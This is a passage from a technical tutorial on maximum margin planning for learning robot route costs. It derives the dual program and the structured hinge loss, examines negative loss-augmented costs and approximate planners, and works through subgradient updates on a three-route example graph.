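The dual of this linear program follows in three steps.

1. Pick any number v(x) for each state, with v = 0 at the goal. Multiply the flow equation of each state by its number and add up all the equations. After collecting the terms that belong to each state-action pair, the result is Σ s(x) v(x) = Σ μ(x, a) [v(x) − Σ p(x′ | x, a) v(x′)], where the sum inside the brackets runs over the next states x′.

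2. Suppose that the expression in brackets never exceeds the loss-augmented cost. In other words, v(x) ≤ c̃(x, a) + Σ p(x′ | x, a) v(x′) for every state-action pair. Since the counts are not negative, the right-hand side of the equation in step 1 is then at most Σ c̃(x, a) μ(x, a). So Σ s(x) v(x) is a lower bound on the loss-augmented cost of every policy at once.

3. Choose the numbers that make this lower bound as high as possible. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the highest lower bound equals the lowest loss-augmented cost, provided that a lowest cost exists.

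In the lecture slides *Robot Learning*, Oh derives the same constraints by writing all the flow equations as one matrix equation, Bμ = s, and applying the standard rule for the dual.

The largest v(x) that the constraints allow is the value of state x, which is the lowest loss-augmented cost of getting from x to the goal. On the three-route graph with weights of (0.5, 0.4), an ordinary step costs 0.5, a step onto a grass cell costs 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and a step onto one of the detour's cells b1 to b4 costs 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Working backwards from the goal gives v(e3) = 1.5 and v(b1) = −0.5. At e2, the two moves give upper bounds of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so v(e2) is at most −1. Continuing to the start gives v(S) = 0. The expert path costs 3, so the slack is 3 − 0 = 3, which is the detour's penalty.

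Putting the dual into the constraint gives the compact form that Ratliff and colleagues published:

minimize ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ βᵢ ξᵢ^q over w, ξ and v

subject to

- w · Fᵢμᵢ ≤ Σ sᵢ(x) vᵢ(x) + ξᵢ for every example i;
- vᵢ(x) ≤ w · fᵢ(x, a) − lᵢ(x, a) + Σ pᵢ(x′ | x, a) vᵢ(x′) for every example i and every state-action pair.

The dual helps because its maximization over v can be dropped from the constraints. When the upper limit is a minimum over policies, the constraint must hold for every policy, but when the limit is a maximum over v, one suitable v that satisfies the constraint is enough. The solver can therefore search for v and w together, and the constraints are linear in the unknowns.

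The size of the program now depends on the map instead of the number of routes. On the grid of 20 by 20 cells where the robot moves only right and down, there are more than 35 billion routes but only 760 moves, so 761 constraints are enough. On a 21 by 21 grid, the number of routes almost quadruples to about 138 billion, while the moves increase to 840.

On maps with loops, the value constraints also set a minimum cost for going round a loop. Suppose the robot on the three-route graph could also step back from b2 to b1. Going back and forth once would add 2w₁ to the cost and 2 to the loss. If w₁ were 0.5, each round would lower the loss-augmented cost by 1, and there would be no lowest cost. In the quadratic program, adding the constraints for the two moves gives 0 ≤ 2w₁ − 2, so w₁ must be at least 1. Slack doesn't appear in these constraints, so this bound holds for every value of C. On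 an undiscounted grid where the robot can always turn round, the program therefore imposes a minimum cost on many pairs of cells, regardless of what the expert did.

### The min-max formulation of 2005

This derivation is a special case of the min-max formulation in *Learning Structured Prediction Models* (Taskar, Chatalbashev and colleagues, 2005), which applies to any prediction problem that a convex program of manageable size can solve. The method replaces the constraints on individual outputs with a single maximum (it uses scores, where higher is better), takes the dual of that inner problem, and solves for the weights and the dual variables together. One of the paper's examples assigns reviewers to papers, with weights that measure how much the words on a reviewer's web page matter for judging a paper. In both that example and planning, the loss changes only the numbers in the inner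 problem's objective, so the program that finds the best output can also find the hardest alternative.

Taskar and colleagues justify the joint search slightly differently. Suboptimal dual variables make the constraint tighter than necessary, which can only make the weights worse, so optimizing everything together drives the dual variables to their optimal values. Taskar and colleagues present the case in which some weights satisfy every margin, and mention slack only as a possible addition. Maximum margin planning adds the slack, the per-example weights and the exponent, and its dual variables can be interpreted as state values.

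The 2005 paper also covers problems with no known compact convex program. One is pairing the members of a single group, such as the cysteines that bond in pairs in a protein. Listing every possible exchange of partners is impractical, but a set of shortest distances between the members exists exactly when no exchange would improve the pairing. The learning problem can therefore include these distances as unknowns. State values play a similar role in planning, because any v that satisfies the constraints proves that no policy violates the expert path's margin by more than the slack.

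Textbooks sometimes present maximum margin planning without this compact program. Gammelli and colleagues, for example, keep a list of the policies found so far, require a margin against each, and use a single slack variable for all of them. This avoids a large program, but the constraints cover only the policies on the list. Their example margin is the number of states in which two policies choose different actions. It would not fit the flow program, because it also counts states that the policies never visit.

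### Two kinds of counts

The factored dual that Taskar and colleagues derived for Markov networks also replaced whole outputs with local quantities that obey flow conditions, but these marginals differ from visitation counts. The marginals are unknowns of the training problem and measure how strongly each part of the wrong outputs affects the weights. The visitation counts in the planning program belong to the inner problem, where the weights are fixed, and describe what one policy does. Replacing the inner problem with its dual removes these counts and leaves only the expert's counts μᵢ, as data.

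Taking the dual of the whole quadratic program connects the two. With q = 1, the dual variables of the value constraints are the visitation counts of a mixture of the hardest alternatives, multiplied by Cβᵢ/n. The weights are then the mixture's total features minus the expert's, multiplied by the same factor and summed over the examples. On the three-route graph with C = 2, the mixture is 35% shortcut and 65% detour. Its total features are (6.6, 0.7), which exceed the expert's (6, 0) by (0.6, 0.7). Doubling this difference gives the weights (1.2, 1.4) in the table above.

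### Eliminating the slack

The slack costs something, so at the optimum a solver makes it no larger than the constraint demands. Ratliff and colleagues therefore replace ξᵢ with the amount by which the expert path misses its margin. This amount is the structured hinge loss:

hᵢ(w) = w · Fᵢμᵢ − min over μ in Gᵢ of (w · Fᵢμ − lᵢ · μ).

Dividing the objective by C and writing λ for 1/C turns the training problem into a function of the weights alone:

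minimize (1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ hᵢ(w)^q + (λ/2) ‖w‖².

On the three-route graph, h(w) is the largest of three values, one per route: 0 for the expert path, 2 + 2w₁ − 2w₂ for the shortcut and 4 − 2w₁ for the detour. Each is linear in the weights, so their maximum is convex, with kinks where two routes tie for the largest value. At (1, 2) the expert path is the cheapest, but h is 2 because the detour costs only 2 more than the expert path and the required margin, equal to the detour's loss, is 4.

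In *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007) use only q = 1 for simplicity and remark that the objective is convex for any power of at least 1. This is true if h is never negative. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues argue that h meets this condition because the expert policy belongs to Gᵢ. The minimum loss-augmented cost over Gᵢ therefore cannot exceed the expert's own loss-augmented cost, which is at most the expert's cost. Accordingly, the 2006 quadratic program has no separate constraint requiring slack to be non-negative.

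### When the hinge becomes negative

The argument holds for any path on a map where every move succeeds. But the 2006 formulation accepts a trajectory or a full policy as the demonstration, and it allows moves with random outcomes. The flow conditions then require an average over all possible trajectories, and a demonstrated trajectory is only one of them.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a road of 8 steps or across a frozen pond. Half of the time, the crossing takes 2 steps. The other half, the robot slides off course and needs 10 steps, so the average is 6. Each step costs w, and the expert crosses the pond. The loss is 4 for taking the road and 0 for crossing, however the crossing turns out. If the demonstration is the expert's policy, then

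h(w) = 6w − min(6w, 8w − 4),

which falls to zero at w = 2 and stays there. Now suppose the demonstration is one lucky crossing. Its counts put a full visit on the good outcome and none on the bad one, where the flow conditions demand half a visit each. It therefore lies outside Gᵢ, and it costs less than any policy can achieve on average:

h(w) = 2w − min(6w, 8w − 4).

This is negative for any w above 2/3, and from w = 2 onwards it equals −4w.

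With q = 1 and no lower limit on the slack, negative slack lowers the objective by an amount that grows with w. For this single example with β = 1, the best weight is 4C, so C = 10 gives a weight of 40, compared with 2 for the policy. The scale of the weight doesn't change the robot's plans when there is only one feature, but with several features the same effect raises the cost of whatever the expert avoided by chance. Requiring slack to be non-negative, as the program in *Learning to Search* explicitly does, stops the growth but does not fix this example. For a large C, the weight then settles at 2/3, where the road costs only 1.33 more than the average crossing, although the road's loss requires a difference of 4.

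With q = 2, the quadratic program and the hinge form are no longer equivalent. A solver for the quadratic program can set the slack to zero, because zero meets the constraint and has the smallest square. The hinge form squares the negative number, so it penalizes the lucky crossing for beating its margin, and the objective is no longer convex. A second demonstration, on an ordinary map, shows the effect. The expert's 6 steps there compete with a route of 8 steps and a loss of 4. With equal β and a very large C, the quadratic program gives w = 2. The hinge form gives w = 0.8, and the ordinary demonstration misses its margin by 2.4 because a larger w would increase the penalty on the lucky crossing.

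An unlucky crossing instead pushes the weight down, because its h is 4w for w ≥ 2. If lucky and unlucky runs appear in their true proportions, with the same loss and the same β, their errors cancel for q = 1, because h is linear in the expert's counts. Clipping negative values to zero or squaring prevents this cancellation. The safest remedy is to compute the expert policy's counts from the transition probabilities, but this requires knowing what the expert would do in states the demonstration never reached. The 2006 route-planning experiments used q = 2 but did not face this problem, because they ran on grid maps with A*, which plans as if every move succeeds.

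### Why the program is still too large

Linear growth in the number of moves is far better than exponential growth, but real maps have many moves. A map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with eight neighbours per cell has about 8 million. The program has one constraint for each move and one value for each cell. With 30 features, a constraint contains up to 32 non-zero numbers, so storing the constraints for a single map takes about 2 gigabytes. Because all the examples share the same weights, the solver has to handle them together. The constraints for a hundred maps take about 200 gigabytes, not counting the memory the solver uses for its calculations.

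Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan report in *Structured Prediction via the Extragradient Method* that the commercial solver MOSEK ran out of memory on much smaller quadratic programs for two tasks. One was to separate puppets from background clutter in laser scans with about 37,000 points and 88,000 links between them. The other was to match English and French words in 5,000 sentence pairs, with about 555,000 possible matches. Their method keeps the inner problem instead of taking its dual. Each round takes a trial step that changes the weights and outputs together, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using the gradients from the trial point. Training took three to four hours per task on a Pentium 4 machine.

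Computation time is a problem as well as memory. Ratliff and colleagues observe that the quadratic program is at least as hard as the linear program for a single Markov decision process, and robot planners avoid even that linear program because specialized algorithms are faster. A general solver has to find a consistent value for every cell in the map, while A* may never look at most of them. *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) gives the same reason for calling a direct solution intractable in practice, despite the program's polynomial size.

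The weights are the only variables the maps share. Once they are fixed, the program separates into one problem per map, and each example's slack can be computed from a single run of a planner on that map's loss-augmented costs.

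## Planning on loss-augmented costs

The training program checks every margin on a map with a single planner run by subtracting the loss of each move from its cost and then planning as usual. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues describe the subtraction as a handicap that makes the training problem harder than the one the robot will face later.

### One search for all the margins

A path with visitation counts μ misses its margin by

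L(μ) − (w · Fμ − w · Fμᵢ) = w · Fμᵢ − (w · Fμ − L(μ)).

The expert path's cost, w · Fμᵢ, is the same whatever the alternative. The path that misses its margin by the most is therefore the one with the lowest value of w · Fμ − L(μ). If the loss is decomposable, then L(μ) = l · μ and

w · Fμ − L(μ) = Σ [w · f(x, a) − l(x, a)] μ(x, a).

The right-hand side is the total cost of the path on a map where each move costs w · f(x, a) − l(x, a). Planners minimize such totals, so the lowest-cost path on this map is the worst violation. Subtracting its total from the expert path's ordinary cost gives the structured hinge loss. The argument requires only that the totals be linear, so it also covers policies on maps where moves can fail. The planner is then a method such as value iteration, which updates every state's value until the values settle.

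The converse holds too. Suppose that some set of costs c̃, one per move, gives every path a total of w · Fμ − L(μ) + k, where k is the same for all paths. Then

L(μ) = (wF − c̃) · μ + k.

Every path enters the goal exactly once, so the constant k can be assigned to the moves into the goal. The loss is then a sum of amounts for each move, so it is decomposable. For a loss that is not decomposable, no cost map reproduces the loss-augmented totals. A designer could still choose costs that lead the planner to the right path, but only after finding that path by another method.

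Tsochantaridis and colleagues also point out that, for structured outputs in general, a loss that decomposes like the features can be folded into the weight vector. In planning, the loss becomes one more feature of each move, with a weight fixed at −1, and the planner's code stays the same. This feature depends on the expert path, so it exists only during training, and the trained robot plans on ordinary costs.

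### A run on the three-route graph

With weights of (1, 1.5), an ordinary step costs 1 and a step onto grass costs 2.5. The loss is 1 for each cell that the expert did not visit. Subtracting the loss leaves 1.5 for each grass cell, 0 for each of the detour's cells b1 to b4, and 1 for every other cell.

| Route | Ordinary cost | Loss | Loss-augmented cost | Amount by which it misses its margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
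| Expert path | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Detour | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the last row without listing the routes:

1. The only move from S leads to e1, for a total of 1. From e1, the algorithm reaches e2 at 2 and g1 at 2.5.
2. It continues from e2, which has the lowest total, and reaches e3 at 3 and b1 at 2. The detour's cells are free, so b2, b3 and b4 also have totals of 2, and e5 has a total of 3.
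3. It then continues from g1 and reaches g2 at 4.
4. From e3 it reaches e4 at 4, and from e5 it reaches the goal at 4. No remaining cell has a lower total, so the search ends and returns the detour.

On ordinary costs, the planner takes the expert path, so a learner that only corrected wrong plans would stop here. The loss-augmented run shows that the expert path costs only 2 less than the detour, short of the required margin of 4. The structured hinge loss is 6 − 4 = 2, and the next weight update will raise the cost of each step.

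A loss-augmented path is often a poor route to drive. On test maps built from laser scans, Ratliff and colleagues found that it was generally worse than the path planned on the learned costs alone, because subtracting the loss from the costs makes the wrong areas attractive. They reason that if a learner does well despite the subtraction, it should do even better without it.

### When the costs become negative

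Each of the detour's cells has a loss-augmented cost of 0 in this example. If w₁ were 0.5, that cost would be −0.5, because a cell's loss-augmented cost is negative whenever its loss exceeds its ordinary cost.

Negative costs don't matter when reading words, because all readings of a word have the same number of letters. Adding a large enough constant to the cost of every letter makes the costs positive without changing which reading is cheapest. But paths differ in length, so adding a constant to the cost of every step can change which path is cheapest. With weights of (0.5, 0.4), the loss-augmented totals are 3 for the expert path, 0.8 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour. Adding 0.5 per step removes all the negative costs but changes the totals to 6, 2.8 and 4, so the planner returns the shortcut instead of the detour. Raising only the negative costs, to 0.01 each, gives totals of 3,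 1.02 and 2.04, so the planner again returns the shortcut.

On a map without loops, a cheapest path still exists when some costs are negative, because there are only finitely many paths. A planner that works backwards from the goal will find it, but Dijkstra's algorithm can fail. It treats a cell's total as final once no other open cell has a lower one, which is valid only if further steps can never reduce a total. With weights of (0.5, 0.4), it reaches g1 at 0.4, g2 at 0.3 and the goal at 0.8, while e2 is still open with a total of 1. It then stops and returns the shortcut, although the path through e2 and the detour has a total of 0. The program would record a hinge loss of 2.2 instead of the true value, 3.

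A* needs an estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost. If every step costs at least a positive amount m, then m times the smallest possible number of remaining steps is such an estimate. As m approaches zero, so does the estimate, and A* loses its advantage over Dijkstra's algorithm. Ratliff and colleagues therefore require costs to be strictly positive.

Loops cause a more serious problem. The quadratic program rules out any weights under which a trip round a loop adds more loss than cost. A learner that only runs a planner doesn't enforce this constraint, so it may reach weights for which there is no minimum-cost path. A single cell can have a negative cost without causing this problem, as long as the sum around every loop is not negative. For example, two cells with ordinary costs of 0.5 and 1.7 and a loss of 1 each have loss-augmented costs of −0.5 and 0.7, so a round trip between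 them still adds 0.2.

If no loop on the map has a negative total cost, a lowest-cost path exists even though some cells have negative costs. The Bellman–Ford algorithm can find it because it keeps revising the totals of all cells instead of finalizing any too early. In the worst case, the number of updates grows with the number of cells times the number of moves. On a map with a million cells and 8 million moves, that is 8 trillion updates, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm examines each move once.

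*Learning to Search* restricts the alternatives on such maps to paths that never return to a cell. There are only finitely many such paths, so a cheapest one exists, but it can be hard to find. If all the cells away from the expert path have the same negative cost, the cheapest path passes through as many of them as possible. Finding it is a version of the longest-path problem, which has no known efficient algorithm.

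### Why the 2006 constraint does not prevent this

*Maximum Margin Planning* offers two ways to keep costs positive. If no feature is ever negative, the learner can keep the cost weights nonnegative by setting any negative ones to zero. Alternatively, it can require a positive cost for each state-action pair and repeatedly correct the weights for the pair that violates this most. Both methods constrain the ordinary cost w · f(x, a), before the loss is subtracted. The weights (0.5, 0.4) satisfy both constraints, since neither weight is negative and every step costs at least 0.5, but the detour's cells still have loss-augmented costs of −0.5.

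The difficulty appears at the first step of training, because the algorithm that Ratliff and colleagues published in 2006 starts with all weights at zero. With a loss of 1 for each cell off the expert's path, the expert's cells cost 0 on the first loss-augmented map and all the others cost −1. On a grid with loops, that map has no cheapest path.

A negative cost can also persist to the end of training. With C = 1, the best weights for the three-route graph are (0.8, 0.6), which give the detour's cells a loss-augmented cost of −0.2. With C = 2, the best weights are (1.2, 1.4) and the cost is 0.2.

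Ratliff and colleagues later had the learner adjust the logarithm of the cost. The cost is then an exponential, so it is always positive, but it can be close to zero. Subtracting a loss of 1 from such a cell's cost gives a loss-augmented cost close to −1, so this method also needs a further safeguard.

### Keeping the search solvable

The most direct safeguard is a higher floor on the ordinary costs:

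w · f(x, a) ≥ l(x, a) + ε for every state-action pair, with a small positive ε.

These constraints are linear in the weights, so the allowed weights still form a convex set. The 2006 procedure of correcting the most violated constraint also still applies. However, good ground can no longer have a very low cost. With a loss of 1 per cell, every road cell off the expert path must cost more than 1. If the expert treats grass as twenty times as bad as road, grass must cost more than 20, which conflicts with the penalty on large weights.

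*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) appears to use such a floor. It compares several methods on road networks and trains maximum margin planning by running Dijkstra's algorithm on margin-augmented rewards. Its settings for this method include margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a "fixed bias" equal to the margin plus 0.001. The learned rewards are never positive, so the costs are never negative. If the bias is added to the cost of every road segment, each cost is still at least 0.001 after the margin is subtracted, which is probably why the bias is there. Training starts from a baseline of travel times predicted from past traffic plus hand-tuned penalties, which avoids the problem of zero weights on the first run.

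This kind of bias adds a cost to every step, so it favours routes with fewer steps. Adding 1 to every step on the three-route graph adds 6 to the expert path but only 4 to the shortcut, so the learner needs a higher grass cost to compensate. The planner should keep the bias after training because the margins include it.

Making the loss smaller reduces the floor that the costs need, but without a floor it has less effect than one might expect. Suppose the designer multiplies the loss by a factor s. Writing the weights as w = su gives

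w · Fμᵢ − min (w · Fμ − s l · μ) = s [u · Fμᵢ − min (u · Fμ − l · μ)],

so the hinge loss is s times the original hinge loss at u. For q = 1, the objective is then s² times the original objective with C replaced by C/s. Halving the loss therefore has the same effect as doubling C and halving the resulting weights. On the three-route graph with C = 1, the best weights change from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.7). The detour's cells now have a loss-augmented cost of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so in this case the smaller loss does help.

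For q = 2, which Ratliff and colleagues used in their 2006 experiments, the squared hinge loss and the squared weights both scale by s², so the best weights are s times the old ones. All loss-augmented costs shrink by a factor of s and keep their signs, so a smaller loss doesn't remove any negative costs at the optimum. Tsochantaridis and colleagues had already warned that with margin rescaling, the designer must calibrate the scale of the loss against the scale of the features.

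Another option is a finite horizon, which limits the path to H steps. The planner calculates the lowest-cost continuation from each cell with one step left, then two, and so on up to H. A lowest-cost path always exists, whatever the signs of the costs, and the hinge loss stays convex in the weights. However, the path can still loop until its steps run out. Suppose the robot on the three-route graph can step back from b2 to b1, the weights are (0.5, 0.4) and H is 20. The eight-step detour has a total of 0. The other 12 steps go back and forth between b1 and b2 and lower the total to −6, which raises the hinge loss from 3 to 9. With a horizon of 40, the hinge loss would be 19. The choice of horizon then influences training more than the expert path does. The calculation also covers the whole map H times, and the best action in a cell can depend on how many steps are left. The 2006 formulation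 considers only policies that ignore the number of steps left, though it describes the extension to policies that use it as straightforward.

Negative costs do not arise if the ordinary costs are positive and the loss counts the expert's cells that a path misses. The expert path on the three-route graph passes through five cells between the start and the goal, so the loss is 5 minus the number of visits to those cells. Subtracting this loss adds 1 to the cost of each expert cell and takes 5 off the total of every path. The planner can ignore the 5 because it doesn't affect the ranking. Loops over the expert's cells cannot lower the total, because each additional visit adds a positive cost.

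With weights of (1, 1.5), the planner's totals under this loss are 11 for the expert path, 8 for the shortcut and 11 for the detour. Subtracting 5 from each leaves 6, 3 and 6. The shortcut is now the worst violation, with a hinge loss of 3, because it misses four expert cells while the detour misses only two. This remedy also changes which mistakes the learner treats as serious, so a designer should not adopt it for computational reasons alone.

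### Losses that cannot be assigned to cells

Some losses cannot be subtracted cell by cell even if all costs are positive. The simplest example is 0-1 loss, which is 0 for the expert path and 1 for any other path. It is decomposable on the three-route graph because each wrong route leaves the expert path only once, so the designer can assign a loss of 1 to the move from e1 to g1 and a loss of 1 to the move from e2 to b1. This fails when one path can contain two separate mistakes, because the losses on that path would sum to 2 instead of 1.

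Suppose an expert path has two places where the robot can step around a cell and rejoin the path. Each side step replaces one expert cell with a cell that costs 0.5 more. Of the four possible routes, the expert path and the route with both side steps together have the same visitation counts as the two routes with one side step. For any quantity that is a sum over moves, the first and last rows of the following table must therefore add up to the same number as the two middle rows.

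| Route | Extra cost | Charge with Hamming loss | Charge with 0-1 loss | Charge with slack rescaling and Hamming loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First side step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second side step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both side steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the Hamming loss with margin rescaling passes this test. With the 0-1 loss, the outer rows add up to 0 and the middle rows to 1, so no assignment of costs to cells can produce these charges.

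For 0-1 loss, the worst violation is the cheapest path other than the expert path. If an ordinary planner returns some other path, that path is the worst violation. If it returns the expert path, the program must find the second-best path, as Tsochantaridis and colleagues explain, because the expert path may be cheaper by less than the margin. On the three-route graph with weights of (1, 1.2), the expert path costs 6 and the shortcut costs 6.4. The planner correctly returns the expert path, but the gap of 0.4 is less than the required margin of 1, so the hinge loss is 0.6.

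The program can find the second-best path by blocking one move of the expert path at a time and planning again. Any other path without loops omits at least one of those moves, so the lowest-cost result is the second-best path. An expert path of 600 steps requires 600 additional planner runs.

Slack rescaling fails the test for a different reason. Its charge is the product

(l · μ) × (1 + w · Fμᵢ − w · Fμ).

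Multiplying this out produces a term l(x, a) w · f(x′, a′) for every pair of moves on the path. Each move's contribution then depends on all the other moves, whereas in a cost map each move has a fixed value.

The exact method that Bauer and colleagues developed for sequences can be adapted to maps when the loss depends only on the number of errors. The program makes one copy of the map for each possible number of off-expert cells, and the robot moves to the next copy each time it enters one of these cells. A single planner run on ordinary costs then finds the lowest-cost path for each number. On the three-route graph with weights of (0.5, 0.4), these paths cost 3 with no off-expert cells, 2.8 with two and 4 with four. The program can calculate the charges for both kinds of rescaling from these figures. The method also avoids negative costs, because the program applies the loss only after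 planning.

The drawback is the number of copies. A map with a million cells needs about a billion cell copies to allow for up to 1,000 off-expert cells. If the robot can drive in loops, the limit on the count also affects the result, as a finite horizon would.

More complicated losses require the program to track more. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* evaluates routes partly by their overlap with the driver's route, measured as the number of road segments the two share divided by the number that appear in either. A loss based on this measure would depend on the number of shared segments and the length of the route. The recorded drives average about 100 segments, so allowing routes of up to 200 segments would take roughly 20,000 copies of the road network. For an arbitrary loss, Bauer and colleagues see no better method than checking every output.

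### Planners that miss the worst violation

Robots often use approximate planners to save time. A common shortcut is to multiply the A* estimate of the remaining cost by a factor greater than 1, which makes the search head for the goal more directly. If all costs are positive, the cost of the path it finds is at most that factor times the minimum.

A path that is good enough to drive may not be good enough for training. On the three-route graph with weights of (1, 1.5), the cheapest loss-augmented path costs 4. With a = 1.5, the guarantee allows the planner to return the expert path, which costs 6. The program would then record a hinge loss of 0 instead of 2 and find nothing to correct. It can at least calculate how much it might be missing. If the planner returns a path with a loss-augmented cost of c, the cheapest path costs at least c/a, so the hinge loss is at most

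w · Fμᵢ − c/a.

Here this upper bound is 6 − 6/1.5 = 2, the true value. The possible error grows with the route's total cost. If the expert path costs 600 and a planner with a = 1.05 returns it, the program could miss a violation of almost 29.

Finley and Joachims prove a bound of the same kind for structured support vector machines. They also show that the cutting-plane method stops after a limited number of rounds whether the search covers too few outputs or too many. If it covers too few, training may stop while some margins are still violated, because the search missed the outputs that violate them. Searching too many ensures that all the real outputs satisfy their constraints to within the chosen tolerance when training stops, but the extra constraints may lead to worse weights. In tests on assigning several labels to each example, training was more robust with the larger sets.

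If a vehicle cannot turn sharply, a planner that ignores its turning radius also searches paths the vehicle could never drive. The expert path then has to beat some of those paths too. This may push the weights further than necessary, but the search still covers every drivable path.

Searching only a short list of candidates leaves out too many paths. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* rejected a design that would have ranked about five candidate routes for each trip, because the driver's own route was often not among them. In maximum margin planning, an incomplete list could also make the hinge loss negative. With weights of (3, 5), the expert path costs 18, and the shortcut and the detour both have loss-augmented costs of 20. If the list contains only those two, the hinge loss is −2, although its true value is 0. Adding the expert path to every list prevents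 this with almost no extra computation, but training still doesn't penalize bad routes that are missing from the list.

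## Learning the weights by repeated planning

Running a planner on loss-augmented costs gives the hinge loss and a path the learner can use to reduce it. The learner compares the features of this path with those of the expert path, adjusts the weights and plans again. Ratliff and colleagues built their training algorithm on this loop so that it could use any fast planner.

### The subgradient

Suppose the planner returns a path with visitation counts μ*. If we hold that path fixed, it misses its margin by

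w · (Fμᵢ − Fμ*) + l · μ*.

This amount is linear in the weights, and its gradient is Fμᵢ − Fμ*, the expert path's total features minus those of the planner's path. At any other weights w′, the hinge loss is the largest such amount over all paths, so it is at least as large as the amount for this one. Therefore

h(w′) ≥ h(w) + (Fμᵢ − Fμ*) · (w′ − w) for every w′.

A vector that satisfies this inequality is a subgradient of h at w. If only one path has the worst violation, the subgradient is the ordinary gradient. If several paths tie, each gives a subgradient, and any weighted average of these subgradients is also a subgradient.

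Adding the regularization term and the chain rule for the exponent q gives a subgradient of the whole objective:

g = λw + (1/n) Σᵢ q βᵢ hᵢ(w)^(q−1) (Fᵢμᵢ − Fᵢμᵢ*).

The learner moves the weights in the direction of −g. This raises the weight of any feature that the planner's path has more of than the expert path, and lowers the weight of any feature that the planner's path has less of. The λw term pulls all the weights towards zero. With q = 1, every map with a violation contributes its full feature difference, however small the violation is. With q = 2, the difference is multiplied by 2hᵢ(w), so a map with twice the violation has twice the influence.

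### The algorithm

The 2006 algorithm takes the training maps, the constant λ, a list of step sizes α₁, α₂, … and a number of rounds T:

1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. Run the planner on the loss-augmented costs of every map and add up the features along each path it returns.
3. Compute g from the formula above.
4. Replace w with w − αₜg.
5. If the weights have to satisfy constraints, project them onto the allowed set.
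6. Repeat from step 2 until T rounds are complete, then return the weights.

On a map with loops, zero weights can leave the planner without a cheapest path, so the learner needs a different starting point there.

Projection replaces the weights with the nearest ones that satisfy the constraints, which must describe a convex set. Besides keeping costs positive, constraints can express what a designer already knows, for example that a step onto grass costs at least three times as much as an ordinary step. On the three-route graph this means w₁ + w₂ ≥ 3w₁, or w₂ ≥ 2w₁, and projection moves the weights (1, 1.5) to (0.8, 1.6). The projection can be approximate, provided it never moves the weights farther from any allowed point. Ratliff and colleagues also suggest penalizing the distance from a prior guess w₀ instead of from zero, which changes λw in the subgradient to λ(w − w₀).

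### Updates on the three-route graph

The expert path has total features of (6, 0), the shortcut (4, 2) and the detour (8, 0). When the planner returns the detour, the subgradient of the hinge loss is (6, 0) − (8, 0) = (−2, 0). With a step of 0.1 and no regularizer, the update adds 0.2 to w₁. When the planner returns the shortcut, the subgradient is (2, −2), so the update subtracts 0.2 from w₁ and adds 0.2 to w₂. The table below starts from the weights (1, 1.5). Its last column gives the squared distance to (2, 3), the shortest weight vector that meets every margin.

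| Weights | Shortcut misses by | Detour misses by | Hinge loss | Squared distance to (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.25 |
| (1.2, 1.5) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.89 |
| (1.4, 1.5) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.61 |
| (1.2, 1.7) | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.33 |

The second update increases the hinge loss from 1.6 to 1.8. Raising the cost of a step makes the detour less attractive, but it also favors the shortcut, which has fewer steps. The two violations are equal at w₁ = 1.25, and beyond that point the shortcut's violation grows. The hinge loss reaches zero after 21 updates, at (2, 3.1), but rises in eight of them. Because of such increases, Ratliff and colleagues avoid the name "subgradient descent". Their 2007 version of the algorithm returns the weights with the lowest objective from any round, instead of the last ones.

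Choosing each step size to lower the objective as much as possible would not solve the problem. From (1, 1.5), the best step in the direction of −g ends at (1.25, 1.5), where both routes miss their margins by 1.5. Any step from there against either route's subgradient increases the other route's violation, so the learner is stuck, even though adding 0.1 to w₁ and 0.3 to w₂ would lower the hinge loss to 1.3. In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues said they fixed the step sizes in advance because of this danger of stopping at a suboptimal point.

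The method works because the weights get closer to the optimum even when the objective rises. If w* is a minimum of the objective c, the definition of a subgradient implies that

‖w − αg − w*‖² ≤ ‖w − w*‖² − 2α [c(w) − c(w*)] + α²‖g‖².

For the second update in the table, the right-hand side is 2.89 − 2 × 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.01 × 4 = 2.61, which equals the new squared distance. The last term limits how close the weights can get to w* with a fixed step size. Once c(w) − c(w*) is less than half of α‖g‖², the inequality no longer guarantees that an update will bring them closer. In the 20th update, for example, the weights move from (2, 2.9) to (1.8, 3.1), and the squared distance grows from 0.01 to 0.05.

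### Why the perceptron stops earlier

The structured perceptron, which Collins introduced in 2002, uses the same kind of update but runs the planner on ordinary costs. It minimizes the difference between the expert path's cost and the lowest cost of any path. At (1, 1.5) the plan is already right, so the perceptron makes no update, whereas maximum margin planning makes 21.

If the perceptron starts from weights (1, 0.5), the planner takes the shortcut, and two updates with a step of 0.1 move the weights to (0.6, 0.9). The expert path now has a cost of 3.6 and the shortcut 4.2, so learning stops. The perceptron's objective does not reward a wider gap, and it does not exclude zero weights, where the hinge loss is 4.

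A fixed margin of 1 for every wrong path would already be satisfied at (1, 1.5), because both alternatives cost at least 1 more than the expert path. Only a margin that grows with the loss makes the learner widen the cost gap between the detour and the expert path.

Ratliff and colleagues compared all three objectives on the handwritten words from the 2003 tests. The perceptron overfitted very quickly, the fixed margin did somewhat better, and the margin based on the loss generalized best. This seems to conflict with the results of Balamurugan and colleagues, who found similar accuracy for margin training and the averaged perceptron. The difference may be due to averaging the weights over all the updates, a common remedy for overfitting that Ratliff and colleagues do not mention using in their 2007 comparison.

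### Constant and shrinking steps

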